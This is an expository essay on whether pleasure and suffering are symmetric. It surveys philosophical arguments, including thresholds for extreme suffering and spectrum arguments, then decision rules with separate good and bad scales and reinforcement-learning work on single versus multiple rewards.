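In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver uses brain research to argue against three ways of treating pleasure and pain as mirror images. The first comes from Epicurus, who thought the greatest pleasure is the complete absence of pain. Shriver answers that pleasure and pain depend on different parts of the brain. After damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, some patients still feel pain but say it no longer bothers them. Damage to the ventral pallidum can leave people unable to feel pleasure.

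Shriver next challenges Bentham's idea that a unit of enjoyment raises well-being as much as a unit of suffering lowers it. He cites studies in which people needed about three times as much positive as negative feeling to do well, although critics later discredited the mathematics behind the best-known figure, 2.9. The philosopher James Griffin had already suggested a simple way to save Bentham's view, which is to relabel three units of pleasure as one if they balance one unit of pain. The studies also measured things like whether marriages last and business teams succeed, rather than how much a feeling is worth to the person who has it.

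Shriver's main argument is against a broader assumption, suggested by a remark of the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that whatever is true of enjoyment and well-being is also true of suffering and ill-being. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can suffer without wanting the suffering to stop.
2. People and animals can enjoy something without wanting more of it.
3. So suffering has a necessary connection with desire, and pleasure doesn't.
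4. Therefore we can't assume that the two contribute to well-being in the same way.

Some of the evidence for the second premise comes from studies of rats with damage to the brain's motivational system. The rats still made the facial expressions that go with liking sugar but made no effort to get it. The first premise is less secure. The brain areas behind the unpleasantness of pain also seem to drive avoidance, but Shriver admits that this research is at an early stage and later results could undermine the argument.

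The last step also depends on a link between desire and well-being. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter can accept the first three steps and deny that wanting a pleasure to continue adds anything to its value. Even if pleasure and suffering contribute to well-being in different ways, it doesn't follow that suffering contributes more. Brain research can correct factual mistakes in a moral argument, such as the idea that pleasure is only a lack of pain, but working out how much pleasure would make up for a given amount of suffering also requires a premise about what makes a feeling good or bad for someone.

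In *Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) argues for a difference in kind without using neuroscience. The argument imagines three violinists playing at a party. Newbie would be thrilled if the guests listened but doesn't expect them to. Diva takes attention for granted and hates being ignored. Paycheck only wants the money. Pallies concludes that having the guests' attention is very good for Newbie and lacking it hardly matters to her, whereas for Diva lacking it is very bad and having it hardly matters.

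We can put this in numbers by giving Newbie 10 for attention and 0 for being ignored, and Diva 0 for attention and −10 for being ignored. Both women prefer attention by 10 points. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no natural zero, so it can represent them identically and leave out the difference Pallies describes. But a single scale with a fixed zero can represent that difference, so the example doesn't require a second scale.

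### Does an equally intense pain matter more?

In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) argues that a pain is worse for the person who feels it than an equally intense pleasure is good. This is different from saying that we have a stronger duty to relieve pain, or that pain makes the world worse from an impartial point of view.

Mathison uses a case from the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve to show how duty and personal benefit can differ. A woman will soon develop one of two equally likely conditions. One would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres, and the other would leave her bedridden most of the time. Before she knows which she will get, she has to choose between a complete cure for the mild condition and a partial treatment for the severe one. In surveys, people were generally indifferent between the two treatments, which suggests that the benefits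 are about equal. But when the conditions would affect different people, respondents preferred treating one severe case to treating a few hundred mild ones.

Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, tries to keep duty out of the question by comparing outcomes instead of actions. Smith is the only inhabitant of four separate worlds, and the numbers in the second column show how much pain or pleasure Smith feels. The other columns show what each world is worth to Smith under two possible weights for pain:

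| World | Smith's feeling | Value if pain counts equally | Value if pain counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −10 | −30 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Woodard asks whether the difference between A and B matters more to Smith than the difference between C and D. Each world has one number whether pain counts as much as pleasure or three times as much. With equal weight, both differences are 9. With triple weight, the difference between A and B is 27 and the difference between C and D is still 9.

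The test works only if we can measure how much Smith feels without already judging how good or bad the feeling is. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, Mathison thinks we can do this roughly. Almost everyone would agree that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. Hurka also suggests that equally intense feelings take up similar amounts of attention. Some psychologists think people can match sensations of different kinds, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste, and the same method might work for comparing pleasure and pain.

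Woodard tried a version of this by imagining 30 minutes in a warm bath and 30 minutes of equally intense cold, then asking whether adding both to a life would make it better or worse. Woodard couldn't answer confidently, and suspected that a judgement about value was already influencing the judgement about intensity.

It is also easy to confuse how much a given amount of pain counts with how intense pain can get. Mathison thinks the worst pains are far more intense than the best pleasures. A massage eventually stops being pleasant, but burning someone with more matches only hurts more. If that is right, suffering will often outweigh happiness because there is more of it, even if equal amounts of each count equally. Survey ratings would also be hard to compare, because a 10 for "the worst imaginable" pain would be more intense than a 10 for "the best imaginable" pleasure.

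### Can we compare their intensities at all?

Knutsson (2017) doubts that units of pleasure and pain have a clear meaning. We can't say whether it takes more energy to produce a unit of fear or a unit of pride until we know what counts as a unit of each. One proposal is to define a unit as the smallest difference a person can notice. But if a woman can distinguish 20 levels of pleasure and 40 of pain, this doesn't show that a step of pleasure is the same size as a step of pain.

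Knutsson was replying to a 2012 blog post by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman imagined hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware that does the same for pain. H and D are those amounts of pleasure and pain. Shulman wrote, "By symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D." The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* objects that this assumes the symmetry that Shulman needs to defend.

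Shulman also appealed to the number of neurons involved and to the choices people make. Knutsson answers that we can't compare the neurons behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain until we know which amounts are equal. If we instead use choices, and call a pleasure and a pain equal whenever someone would accept the pain to get the pleasure, the two cancel out by definition. Nobody could then state the view that pain matters more than an equal amount of pleasure.

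*Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Tomasik, 2015) compares what pleasure and pain do. We learn to avoid what causes pain and want it to stop, and we learn to seek what gives pleasure and want it to continue. Many of these effects look like one process with the sign reversed, though the effects on hormones and the body are less clearly opposite. But the neutral point between pleasure and suffering is hard to locate. In Tomasik's example, a simple program learns from rewards between 0 and 1, and the rewards themselves don't show which value is neutral. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 is as pleasant as a reward of 0.3 is unpleasant, but if 1 is neutral, any reward below 1 is suffering.

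Whether happiness can make up for suffering has to be argued separately from whether the mechanisms are symmetric. Tomasik thinks the mechanisms are fairly symmetric, but he also believes that no happiness can make up for extreme torture. Someone else could agree with Shriver that the mechanisms differ and still think that enough happiness makes up for any suffering.

### Why utilitarianism leaves the question open

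People often assume that utilitarians must think enough happiness can make up for any suffering. But the usual form of utilitarianism combines five principles:

1. The consequences of an act determine whether it is right.
2. Only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves.
3. Everyone's pleasure and suffering counts equally.
4. The value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it.
5. The best outcome is the one with the greatest sum.

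These principles imply that we should add welfare up, but they don't specify what kind of quantity it is. To guarantee that happiness can always make up for suffering, we also have to assume that welfare behaves like the real numbers, where enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number.

We could instead describe each person's welfare with a pair of numbers, one for catastrophic suffering and one for everything else. To compare worlds, we add up each number separately across people and compare the totals for catastrophic suffering first. Suppose a world contains one person in catastrophic suffering, at (−1, 0), and a million happy people, each at (0, 10). Its total is (−1, 10,000,000), which ranks below an empty world at (0, 0). Extra happiness still improves this world, but no amount of it can make it rank above the empty one.

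This ranking satisfies all five principles, but we couldn't produce it by adding up one real number per person. If catastrophic suffering comes in whole steps, we could still give each world a single number that preserves the order, as with Clara's headaches. We could also use a number system that includes infinite quantities. If H is larger than every ordinary number, −H + 10 is better than −H, but adding ordinary amounts never brings the total up to zero.

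Giving strict priority to preventing catastrophic suffering breaks the continuity axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The drawback, as with any strict priority, is that no amount of ordinary happiness could justify even a one-in-a-trillion rise in the risk of such suffering.

A single real number can also represent the view that happiness can't always make up for suffering. If the value of happiness levels off as the amount grows and never exceeds 1 million units, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering with a value of −2 million. But this gives up simple addition, and it implies that doubling the number of happy people in a very happy world would add almost no value.

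The five principles therefore allow suffering that nothing can make up for, but they give no reason to believe that any exists.

### The case for suffering that nothing makes up for

One argument that no amount of happiness can make up for some suffering uses a thought experiment in which you are perfectly informed, care only about your own pleasure and suffering, and will live through everyone's life in turn. Your selfish choice is then also the utilitarian one, because everyone's feelings will be yours. If you would refuse 70 years of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness came afterwards, then no amount of happiness makes up for that torture. In this thought experiment, you can't benefit at someone else's expense, but the argument can't persuade someone who would accept the torture.

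The philosophy paper *Pessimism about the Future* considers a much smaller amount of suffering, one hour of torture by electric shock. It argues that believing nothing good could counterbalance this hour is as reasonable as believing something could. Some people already think that no quantity of lemonade is worth as much as reading a Jane Austen novel, or that no number of years with a sore hangnail is as bad as a year of agony. If such gaps can exist between two goods or two bads, there seems to be no reason to rule out one between a bad and a good.

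But suppose we divide the hour into 3,600 seconds and scatter them across an enormously long and happy life. Choosing immediate death over that life looks like a mistake. *Pessimism about the Future* offers two replies. The first is that the scattered seconds are as bad as the hour, but we fail to grasp what they add up to. The second is that torture also involves dread, humiliation and despair, which take time to develop, so we can't understand its badness one second at a time. These replies don't fit together well, because if dread is much of what makes the hour so bad, the scattered seconds should be less bad. The second reply is more convincing, but it makes the case for strict priority depend on an episode's length as well as its intensity.

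Tomasik bases the case on what people want while they are suffering. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that anyone who gives suffering special priority overrides other people's assessments of their own experiences. Tomasik answers that one person's assessments conflict. Someone might calmly agree to be tortured for a later reward, then give up every future pleasure to make the torture stop. Tomasik sides with the person's assessment during the torture, and suggests that suffering passes the threshold when she would no longer consent to continue for any reward.

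This explains where a threshold might come from, but the same reasoning has an awkward implication for pleasure. A person in extreme bliss might accept any amount of future suffering to prolong it a little. If her consent in the moment is decisive during torture, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be decisive here too.

### From agony to headaches, one step at a time

A well-known objection to thresholds starts with a horrific headache containing 100,000 units of pain and a mild one containing 100. Five headaches of 99,999 units seem worse than one of 100,000, and 25 headaches of 99,998 units seem worse again. If we keep taking away one unit and multiplying the number of headaches by five, after 99,900 steps we have 5^99,900 mild headaches, which together are worse than the horrific one. If some pleasure can make up for one mild headache, enough pleasure should make up for all of them, and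 therefore for the horrific headache too.

Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets out a similar argument about how long a pain lasts:

1. There is a finite series of pains from torture to a sore hangnail, each only slightly milder than the one before.
2. For any period of pain, some much longer period of slightly milder pain is worse.
3. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
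4. Therefore some number of years with a sore hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

Most people find the conclusion hard to believe, but every premise looks plausible. One way to reject the second premise is to claim that once a pain has lasted long enough, extra years hardly make it worse. Pummer finds this very implausible, since a vastly longer pain seems vastly worse. Another way to reject it is to claim that somewhere in the series, a slight difference in intensity outweighs any difference in duration. In the headache example, a threshold at 10,000 units would mean that any number of people at 9,999 units is better than one person at 10,001.

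Griffin suggests why such a gap might exist. We might trade a few years of better paintings for more years of slightly worse ones, but refuse to lose the appreciation of beauty altogether. *Pessimism about the Future* applies this to pain, where the quality that appears along the series is agony. It adds that we don't need to know exactly where agony begins, just as we can tell that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs make the difference.

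This comparison explains why nobody can find the threshold, but the step-by-step argument requires only that enough slightly milder pain is worse at every step. A defender of the threshold has to say that this isn't definitely true for some steps in the blurred middle. A similar reply is that the two pains are on a par, in Chang's sense. Pummer thinks this is only slightly more plausible than a sharp threshold, because a slight difference in intensity would still prevent the milder pain from being worse, however long it lasted.

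Tomasik's idea of consent at least locates the threshold, since there may be an intensity at which a person switches from "continue" to "stop". But a small change in a quantity can reverse a decision without being infinitely important, just as one more gram can tip a balance.

The remaining option is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks arguments like this give us strong reason to doubt transitivity, but that we also have strong reason to keep it. Pummer shows that giving it up doesn't help much. Some longer period of torture is clearly worse than two years of torture. Suppose that whenever a pain is worse than those two years, some much longer period of slightly milder pain is worse than them too. Applying this repeatedly leads to the conclusion that some very long period of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Every comparison is with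 the original two years, so the argument never uses transitivity. Someone who accepts Pummer's second premise but rejects this version of it has to explain why extra duration can outweigh a slight difference in intensity in one comparison but not in the other.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion also has to choose torture over a large enough number of minor pains, such as hangnails. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that views giving extreme suffering overriding priority avoid this choice. But those views imply that slight differences can have unlimited importance, so both sides have to accept something that seems wrong.

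### Can we trust intuitions about extremes?

Some philosophers attribute the intuition about hangnails to our poor grasp of large numbers. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits, so nobody can picture a number of headaches that has 69,828 digits. A person who says that no number of headaches could be as bad as torture may be imagining only a few thousand. The same problem affects judgements about whether endless happiness could make up for torture. *Pessimism about the Future* uses only an hour of torture, which makes the suffering easier to imagine but not the happiness.

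Evolution might also mislead us about whether pleasure can make up for suffering. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people could design digital minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst torments. If so, someone who can't think of a pleasure that would make up for an hour of torture may have noticed a limit of human pleasure rather than a fact about value.

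The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that some people still give suffering priority over a pleasure that is clearly more intense. This is good support for giving pain extra weight, because evolution's effect on the extremes doesn't explain that preference. It gives less support to the claim that nothing can make up for extreme suffering, since a heavy weight would produce the same judgements. The organisation also argues that other biases favour happiness. For example, a strong drive to stay alive could make people too willing to believe that the good in life makes up for the bad.

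Even people who have experienced extreme suffering may have trouble judging whether pleasure could make up for it, because they may not remember how it felt. *Pessimism about the Future* quotes the nineteenth-century writer Harriet Martineau, who had excruciating pain from a tumour but could later remember only that the pain had occurred. Someone still in pain may know best how bad it is, but has never felt the bliss that is supposed to make up for it.

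## Models that keep positive and negative value apart

Someone who can't decide how much pleasure makes up for a pain could record the two separately and leave the question open. But when she has to choose, she needs some way to combine them. Suppose Dan has a bad knee and three possible treatments. He scores each one for good (how much better he will walk) and bad (the pain and complications it will cause). In these invented scores, good comes first:

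- A, exercises: (3, 0)
- B, injections: (10, 4)
- C, surgery: (20, 12)

The table starts with plain subtraction and moves gradually further away from it. In the formulas, g stands for good and b for bad.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | g − b | 3 | 6 | 8 | C |
| Weighted difference | g − 2b | 3 | 2 | −4 | A |
| Difference with interaction | g − b − 0.06·g·b | 3 | 3.6 | −6.4 | B |
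| Harm limit | Most g with b at most 5 | 3 | 10 | Over the limit | B |
| Harm first | Least b, with g to break ties | Harm 0 | Harm 4 | Harm 12 | A |
| Dominance only | Drop an option if another is better on one scale and no worse on the other | Stays | Stays | Stays | None |

Dan's scores are the same in every row, but each treatment wins under at least one rule. Keeping two numbers therefore postpones the choice of a rule for combining them, but it makes that choice visible. If Dan's doctor had written down only an 8 for surgery, Dan couldn't have seen that the 8 depends on counting a unit of harm the same as a unit of benefit.

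### Weighted differences

In the weighted difference g − w·b, w is the amount of good needed to make up for one unit of bad. Dan should have surgery if w is below 1.25, injections if it is between 1.25 and 1.75, and exercises if it is higher. Published estimates of how heavily people weigh losses of money have an average of 1.955, with which Dan would choose exercises, and a median of 1.69, with which he would choose injections.

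To use this rule, Dan needs a scale for good and a scale for bad, each with steps of equal value, and an exchange rate between them. He doesn't need to know where either scale has its zero, because adding 10 to every benefit raises every total by 10 and leaves their order the same. The rule can represent people who mind harm more than others do. It also fitted the choices of monkeys offered food together with a puff of air.

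Its weakness is that the exchange rate never changes. Suppose the injections were more painful and scored (10, 7). They would beat exercises only if w were below 1, and surgery only if w were above 2, so no weight could select them. But they would be a reasonable compromise, with much more benefit than exercises and much less harm than surgery, and a harm limit of 8 would select them.

### Adding an interaction

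The interaction term makes each unit of benefit count for less when it comes with harm, as some of the experiments with money and electric shocks suggest. Dan chooses surgery if the coefficient is below 0.01, injections if it is between 0.01 and 0.075, and exercises if it is above 0.075.

Unlike a weighted difference, this rule depends on where zero is, so zero has to be measured too. Suppose Dan measured benefit from a lower starting point, which added 10 to every score for good. Surgery would still score highest under plain subtraction. But under the interactive formula, the top choice would change from injections to exercises, with scores of 11.2 and 13. Dan could undo the change by adjusting the weight on harm, but only if he knew that the zero had moved. Choices among sure outcomes don't reveal a zero, so he would have to find it another way, such as by asking what feels neutral.

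The formula also breaks down at high levels of harm, where extra benefit makes an option worse.

### Limits on harm

With a harm limit, Dan never has to compare a unit of pain with a unit of walking. He only needs to know which treatments stay within the limit and which of those does the most good. This would suit him if, for example, he could manage a week of pain but would lose his job if he were off work for longer.

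Under this rule, harm up to the limit doesn't count, so a treatment scoring (10.1, 5) would beat one scoring (10, 0). Just above the limit, harm outweighs any benefit, so (100, 5.1) would lose to (3, 0). Dan also needs a second rule in case every treatment exceeds the limit, such as choosing the least harmful one.

When outcomes are uncertain, Dan could limit either the harm he actually suffers or the harm he expects on average. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a limit on expected harm can violate two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, independence and continuity.

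With a limit of 5, Dan prefers injections to surgery. Suppose a clinic will give him exercises with 90% probability and another treatment with 10% probability. If the other treatment is injections, he expects 3.7 units of good and 0.4 of bad. If it is surgery, he expects 4.7 and 1.2. Both amounts of bad are within the limit, so he now prefers the chance of surgery. This violates independence, because the 90% chance of exercises is the same in both cases and shouldn't affect which of the other treatments he prefers.

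Dan's preferences also violate continuity. He ranks injections first, exercises second and surgery last, so continuity requires some lottery between injections and surgery to be exactly as good to him as exercises, but no such lottery exists. If the chance of surgery is above 1/8, the expected harm exceeds the limit of 5 and he prefers exercises. If it is 1/8 or less, the lottery is within the limit and has an expected benefit of at least 10, so he prefers the lottery.

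Dan can avoid both problems by scoring each outcome before averaging. As with Clara's headache threshold, the score is g within the limit and −b beyond it. A 10% chance of surgery is then worth 1.5 and a 10% chance of injections is worth 3.7, so he prefers injections in the lottery as well.

### Harm first, or no trade-offs at all

The harm-first rule needs only a ranking of harms and a ranking of benefits. It represents the moral view that preventing harm has strict priority, but it is sensitive to tiny differences in harm. If the exercises caused even a slight ache, Dan would have to do nothing, because doing nothing would score (0, 0).

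*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a program that puts avoiding harm ahead of gaining reward. The program predicts how much reward each action will bring and how many rule violations it will lead to. It then chooses the most rewarding action from those with the fewest expected violations. The paper's main reason for this design is that if rewards can be arbitrarily large, a big enough reward might always outweigh a penalty for breaking a rule. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would be a flawed alternative, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and a second violation would make no further difference.

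Dominance also needs only the two rankings. It would rule out a fourth treatment scoring (9, 5), because injections do more good with less harm. It never imposes a trade-off that Dan hasn't made himself, but it doesn't help him choose between an option that does more good and one that does less harm. It is the extreme case of representing a person by a set of utility functions.

### Pros and cons without numbers

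Most people facing a choice like Dan's would list pros and cons, and would know only roughly how much each one mattered. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, study rules for this situation. In their main example, Luc is choosing between two holidays. The first offers beautiful scenery, a strong pro, against two strong cons: a high price and an airline that people distrust. The second has one strong con, an undemocratic government, and three weak pros: a tennis court, a pool and a disco. The rules give four different answers:

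| Rule | What it compares | Result for Luc |
|---|---|---|
| Separate strongest arguments | The strongest pro of each holiday, then the strongest con of each | First holiday |
| Overall strongest arguments | Only the most important arguments, counting a con of one holiday as a pro of the other | Tie |
| Separate counts | The number of pros and the number of cons, at the most important level where the holidays differ | No ranking |
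| Net counts | Pros minus cons at each level, starting with the most important | Second holiday |

Comparing the strongest pros and the strongest cons separately is a form of dominance, and it can give bad advice. In another example, Luka is choosing between two very expensive gyms. One is in an inconvenient place but has a squash court that he may never use. Price is the strongest con for both gyms, so the rule ignores the location and selects the gym with the squash court. Under a rule that uses net counts, the two prices cancel and Luka picks the other gym.

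Lucy could stay at home or visit her brother's magnificent house on the Riviera, where the only drawback is a mildly annoying sister-in-law. The same rule can't rank these options, because the visit has a pro and a con while staying home has neither. The other three rules in the table all rank the visit higher.

Dubois and colleagues prove that only net counts give a ranking that is complete and transitive, ignores arguments that both options share, and follows the overall strongest arguments whenever these favour one option. Net counts also correctly predicted nearly 80% of about 2,000 decisions that the researchers collected from people. People sometimes found two options impossible to compare, usually where separate counts would give no ranking. Net counts may therefore be better for predicting what people choose, while separate counts may be better for predicting when they struggle to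 compare the options.

Net counts start from two lists, but they are equivalent to a subtraction. In Luc's case, we can count each weak argument as 1 and each strong one as 7, the total number of arguments. Each holiday then gets a single score, 7 − 14 = −7 for the first and 3 − 7 = −4 for the second, so the second wins. The rule also treats a strong pro and a strong con as equally important, so it assumes that good and bad share a scale of importance.

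### When criteria affect one another

Suppose a tenant judges flats by light and safety. She gives 0.3 to a bright flat that is otherwise neutral and −0.5 to an unsafe one. If she scores good and bad separately and subtracts the bad from the good, a bright but unsafe flat gets −0.2. But if light is worth nothing to her in a building where she is afraid to live, the flat should get −0.5.

*Bi-capacities Part I* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2007) describes three increasingly flexible ways to score options like these. The simplest treats good and bad as mirror images. A more flexible one, which includes the later version of prospect theory, scores the satisfied and failed criteria with separate functions, then subtracts the second score from the first. The most flexible, a bi-capacity, gives a separate score to every combination of satisfied and failed criteria, so the tenant can give −0.5 to the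 light but unsafe flat. Satisfying more criteria must never lower the score, and failing more must never raise it.

This flexibility requires a score for every combination of outcomes. With ten criteria, each of which a flat can satisfy, fail or leave neutral, that means 3¹⁰, or 59,049, scores. Two separate functions need at most 2,048 values, and a model with one weight for each criterion's good side and one for its bad side needs 20. Nobody could ask a tenant to score every combination, so analysts would have to assume that most criteria don't affect one another.

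A bi-capacity still produces one score on a scale from bad to good. In *Bi-capacities Part II*, Grabisch and Labreuche (2007) contrast it with another group's proposal, the bipolar capacity, which produces a pair of numbers. The light but unsafe flat might get 0.5 for bad and only 0.1 for good, because the danger reduces the value of the light. Grabisch and Labreuche connect this approach with Cacioppo's view that someone can have a positive and a negative feeling about an option without merging them. According to Dubois and colleagues, the pairs are compared by dominance alone, so many flats remain unranked.

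### Is one reward enough for a learning agent?

Computer scientists have had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called a reward, and learns which actions lead to the highest total. Later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of such a number. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. In their view, one number can represent several objectives as a weighted combination.

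Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an intelligent agent needs several rewards, one for each objective. They pointed out that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises, such as the more painful injections at (10, 7). They also argued that a single number can't represent strict priority for one objective.

Neither point rules out a single number for each outcome. A formula other than a weighted sum could give (10, 7) the highest score, and one number can represent strict priority if the more important objective changes only in whole steps. Both points are stronger objections to the weighted combinations that Silver and colleagues had in mind.

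Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the need for company. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the researchers conclude that no single signal could combine the two. But a signal could give pain a high weight immediately and give hunger more weight as the hours pass. The evidence that animals have many drives doesn't show that one number couldn't guide their choices.

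A practical argument for learning benefit and harm separately is that priorities can change. A program that has learned how much of each an action leads to can adapt almost immediately when someone changes how much each one counts, while a program that has only received the difference between them may have to learn again from the beginning.

### What a single reward can express

Bowling and colleagues proved a theorem about when the reward hypothesis is true, and also formalised it for checking by computer. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent someone's goals if and only if their preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference.

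Under the fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ. This factor depends only on the added step and lies between 0 and 1, so the difference either shrinks or stays the same. In symbols, if t is the step and h is the rest of the future, then u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where u is the value and r is the reward.

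Suppose one painkiller does Dan good but two make him ill. A future in which he takes a tablet is better than one in which he doesn't if he has taken none so far, but worse if he has already taken one. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't turn a positive difference into a negative one, so Dan's preferences violate the axiom. Including the number of tablets he has taken in the description of his situation solves the problem, because the reward for the next tablet can then depend on that number. More generally, the four original axioms are enough to guarantee a reward if it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

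If Dan wants to limit the harm he actually suffers, a program can keep a running total of that harm and use it to set the reward. If he wants to limit his expected harm, keeping a total doesn't help, because his preferences violate the independence axiom.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study goals that combine several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can match such a goal's ranking of all policies (complete ways of behaving) only if the goal is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward gives a half-and-half mixture of two policies the average of their values, which is why harm limits cause problems here, as they did in Dan's lotteries.

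The theorem rules out both a limit on expected harm and a harm-first rule, except in cases where one of the two objectives makes no real difference:

| Rule | When a single Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|
| Harm limit | Every policy stays within the limit, so only good matters |
| Harm limit | No policy gets below the limit, so only harm matters |
| Harm limit | The policies with less harm always do more good |
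| Harm first | All policies do equal harm, or all do equal good |
| Harm first | Good and harm rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |

The result depends on requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the reward only has to make one particular policy the best, a suitable reward always exists, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate use the stricter requirement because programs in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. This is a good reason, especially since a designer might have to know a particular policy beforehand to choose a reward that makes it the best.

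A program can still learn to follow a harm limit or to put avoiding harm first. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms that do each of these using the separate rewards directly.

### Learning about reward and punishment separately

Even when one reward could express a goal, a program might learn more safely from separate reward and punishment signals. Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour explored this idea in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), which introduced the MaxPain algorithm.

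Many learning programs value a situation by the best thing that could happen next. Such a program treats the top of a staircase as harmless if a robot's best move there is to roll away. MaxPain adds a second prediction, based on the worst thing that could happen. Suppose a fall has a punishment value of −10 and each step of delay reduces a prediction by 10%. Moving to the top of the stairs then has a punishment value of −9, and moving to the spot just before it has a value of −8.1. The robot learns to keep its distance from the stairs as well as to avoid the fall.

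Later researchers developed the method further. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) sorts a robot's experiences into two memories, one for learning about reward and one for punishment. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let the two halves of the program influence each other while they learn. Suppose the half that avoids punishment gives a safe route a probability of 90% and a risky one 10%, and the risky route's higher reward triples its odds. The half that seeks reward then takes the safe route 75% of the time. Without the other half's influence, it would take the safe route 25% of the time.

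Wang and Uchibe tested the method in a grid world and on simulated robots. It was safer and learned more steadily than the three methods they compared it with, and it performed competitively at the task. These results support using separate predictions for learning, but they are weaker evidence about how to represent values, for two reasons.

The first is that the program starts with an ordinary single reward and splits it. A positive reward goes to the positive stream and a negative reward goes to the negative stream, while the other stream gets 0. Suppose a single step brings 8 units of good and 8 of bad. The reward is 0, so both streams get 0, just as they would if nothing had happened. The program would therefore represent Ben's party and his drawer the same way. The method separates good and bad that arrive at different times, but it can't represent coactivation within a single step.

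The program also still needs a rule for combining its two halves. While it gathers experience, it mixes their choices using a weight that a designer can fix or the program can adjust. The method doesn't set a limit on harm either. Wang and Uchibe explain that the robot learns from failures such as collisions, whereas methods that set explicit safety constraints try to prevent them.

Mixing two sensible sets of choices can also produce a bad one. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall. One part of its program tries to avoid collisions and the other tries to clean, and each scores the possible moves:

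| Part | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cleaning | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Neither part prefers to go straight on, but the total does best there, so the robot hits the wall. Tajmajer's solution is to let the weights depend on the situation. If cleaning counts for only a fifth as much near a wall, the totals become 0.2, 0.7 and 1, and the robot turns right. (A part whose only job is to avoid collisions probably shouldn't have given 0.6 to driving into a wall in the first place.)

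*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a rat looks for three pieces of cheese. The rat knows the best route to a big piece and a small blue one, and the best route to the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take it straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine its goals first and then plan a route. Models with separate scales for good and bad should likewise combine the values of complete plans instead of averaging the actions each scale recommends.

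### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently mostly moved from asking whether one reward is enough to asking which goals a particular kind of reward can express. Abel and Ho compare rewards to a language. A reward of 7, like a single utility, means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences. Some kinds of reward, like some languages, can express more than others. They cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which a program also tracks a running total, so it can pursue goals such as keeping that total within a certain range. A limit on the harm that someone actually suffers is a goal of this kind.

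Developers who train language models still rely heavily on weighted sums. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that answers should be correct, fluent, safe, properly formatted and to the user's liking, and that one reward can't represent all of these qualities unless developers reduce them to a weighted sum. Methods that use several rewards therefore add them up with carefully chosen weights, and developers have to stop any one reward from dominating the training. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that learning from a fixed weighted sum is equivalent to ordinary learning from a single reward, so having several rewards is not enough to escape the limits that Skalse and Abate proved.

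*LEMUR* (2026) agrees with Vamplew and colleagues. It argues that training a single reward model on people's comparisons can mix up different criteria and lose the structure of human values. Its method instead learns a separate reward model for each objective, each from its own stream of feedback, and trains a set of policies on all of them together. People can then look at the trade-offs before picking a policy, but they still need a reason to prefer one trade-off to another.

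*LEMUR* treats circular preferences as a separate problem. Some other methods can represent circular preferences and train a program on preferences directly, without first converting them into a reward. The paper leaves combining that approach with several objectives to future research.

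## How much detail a model of values should keep

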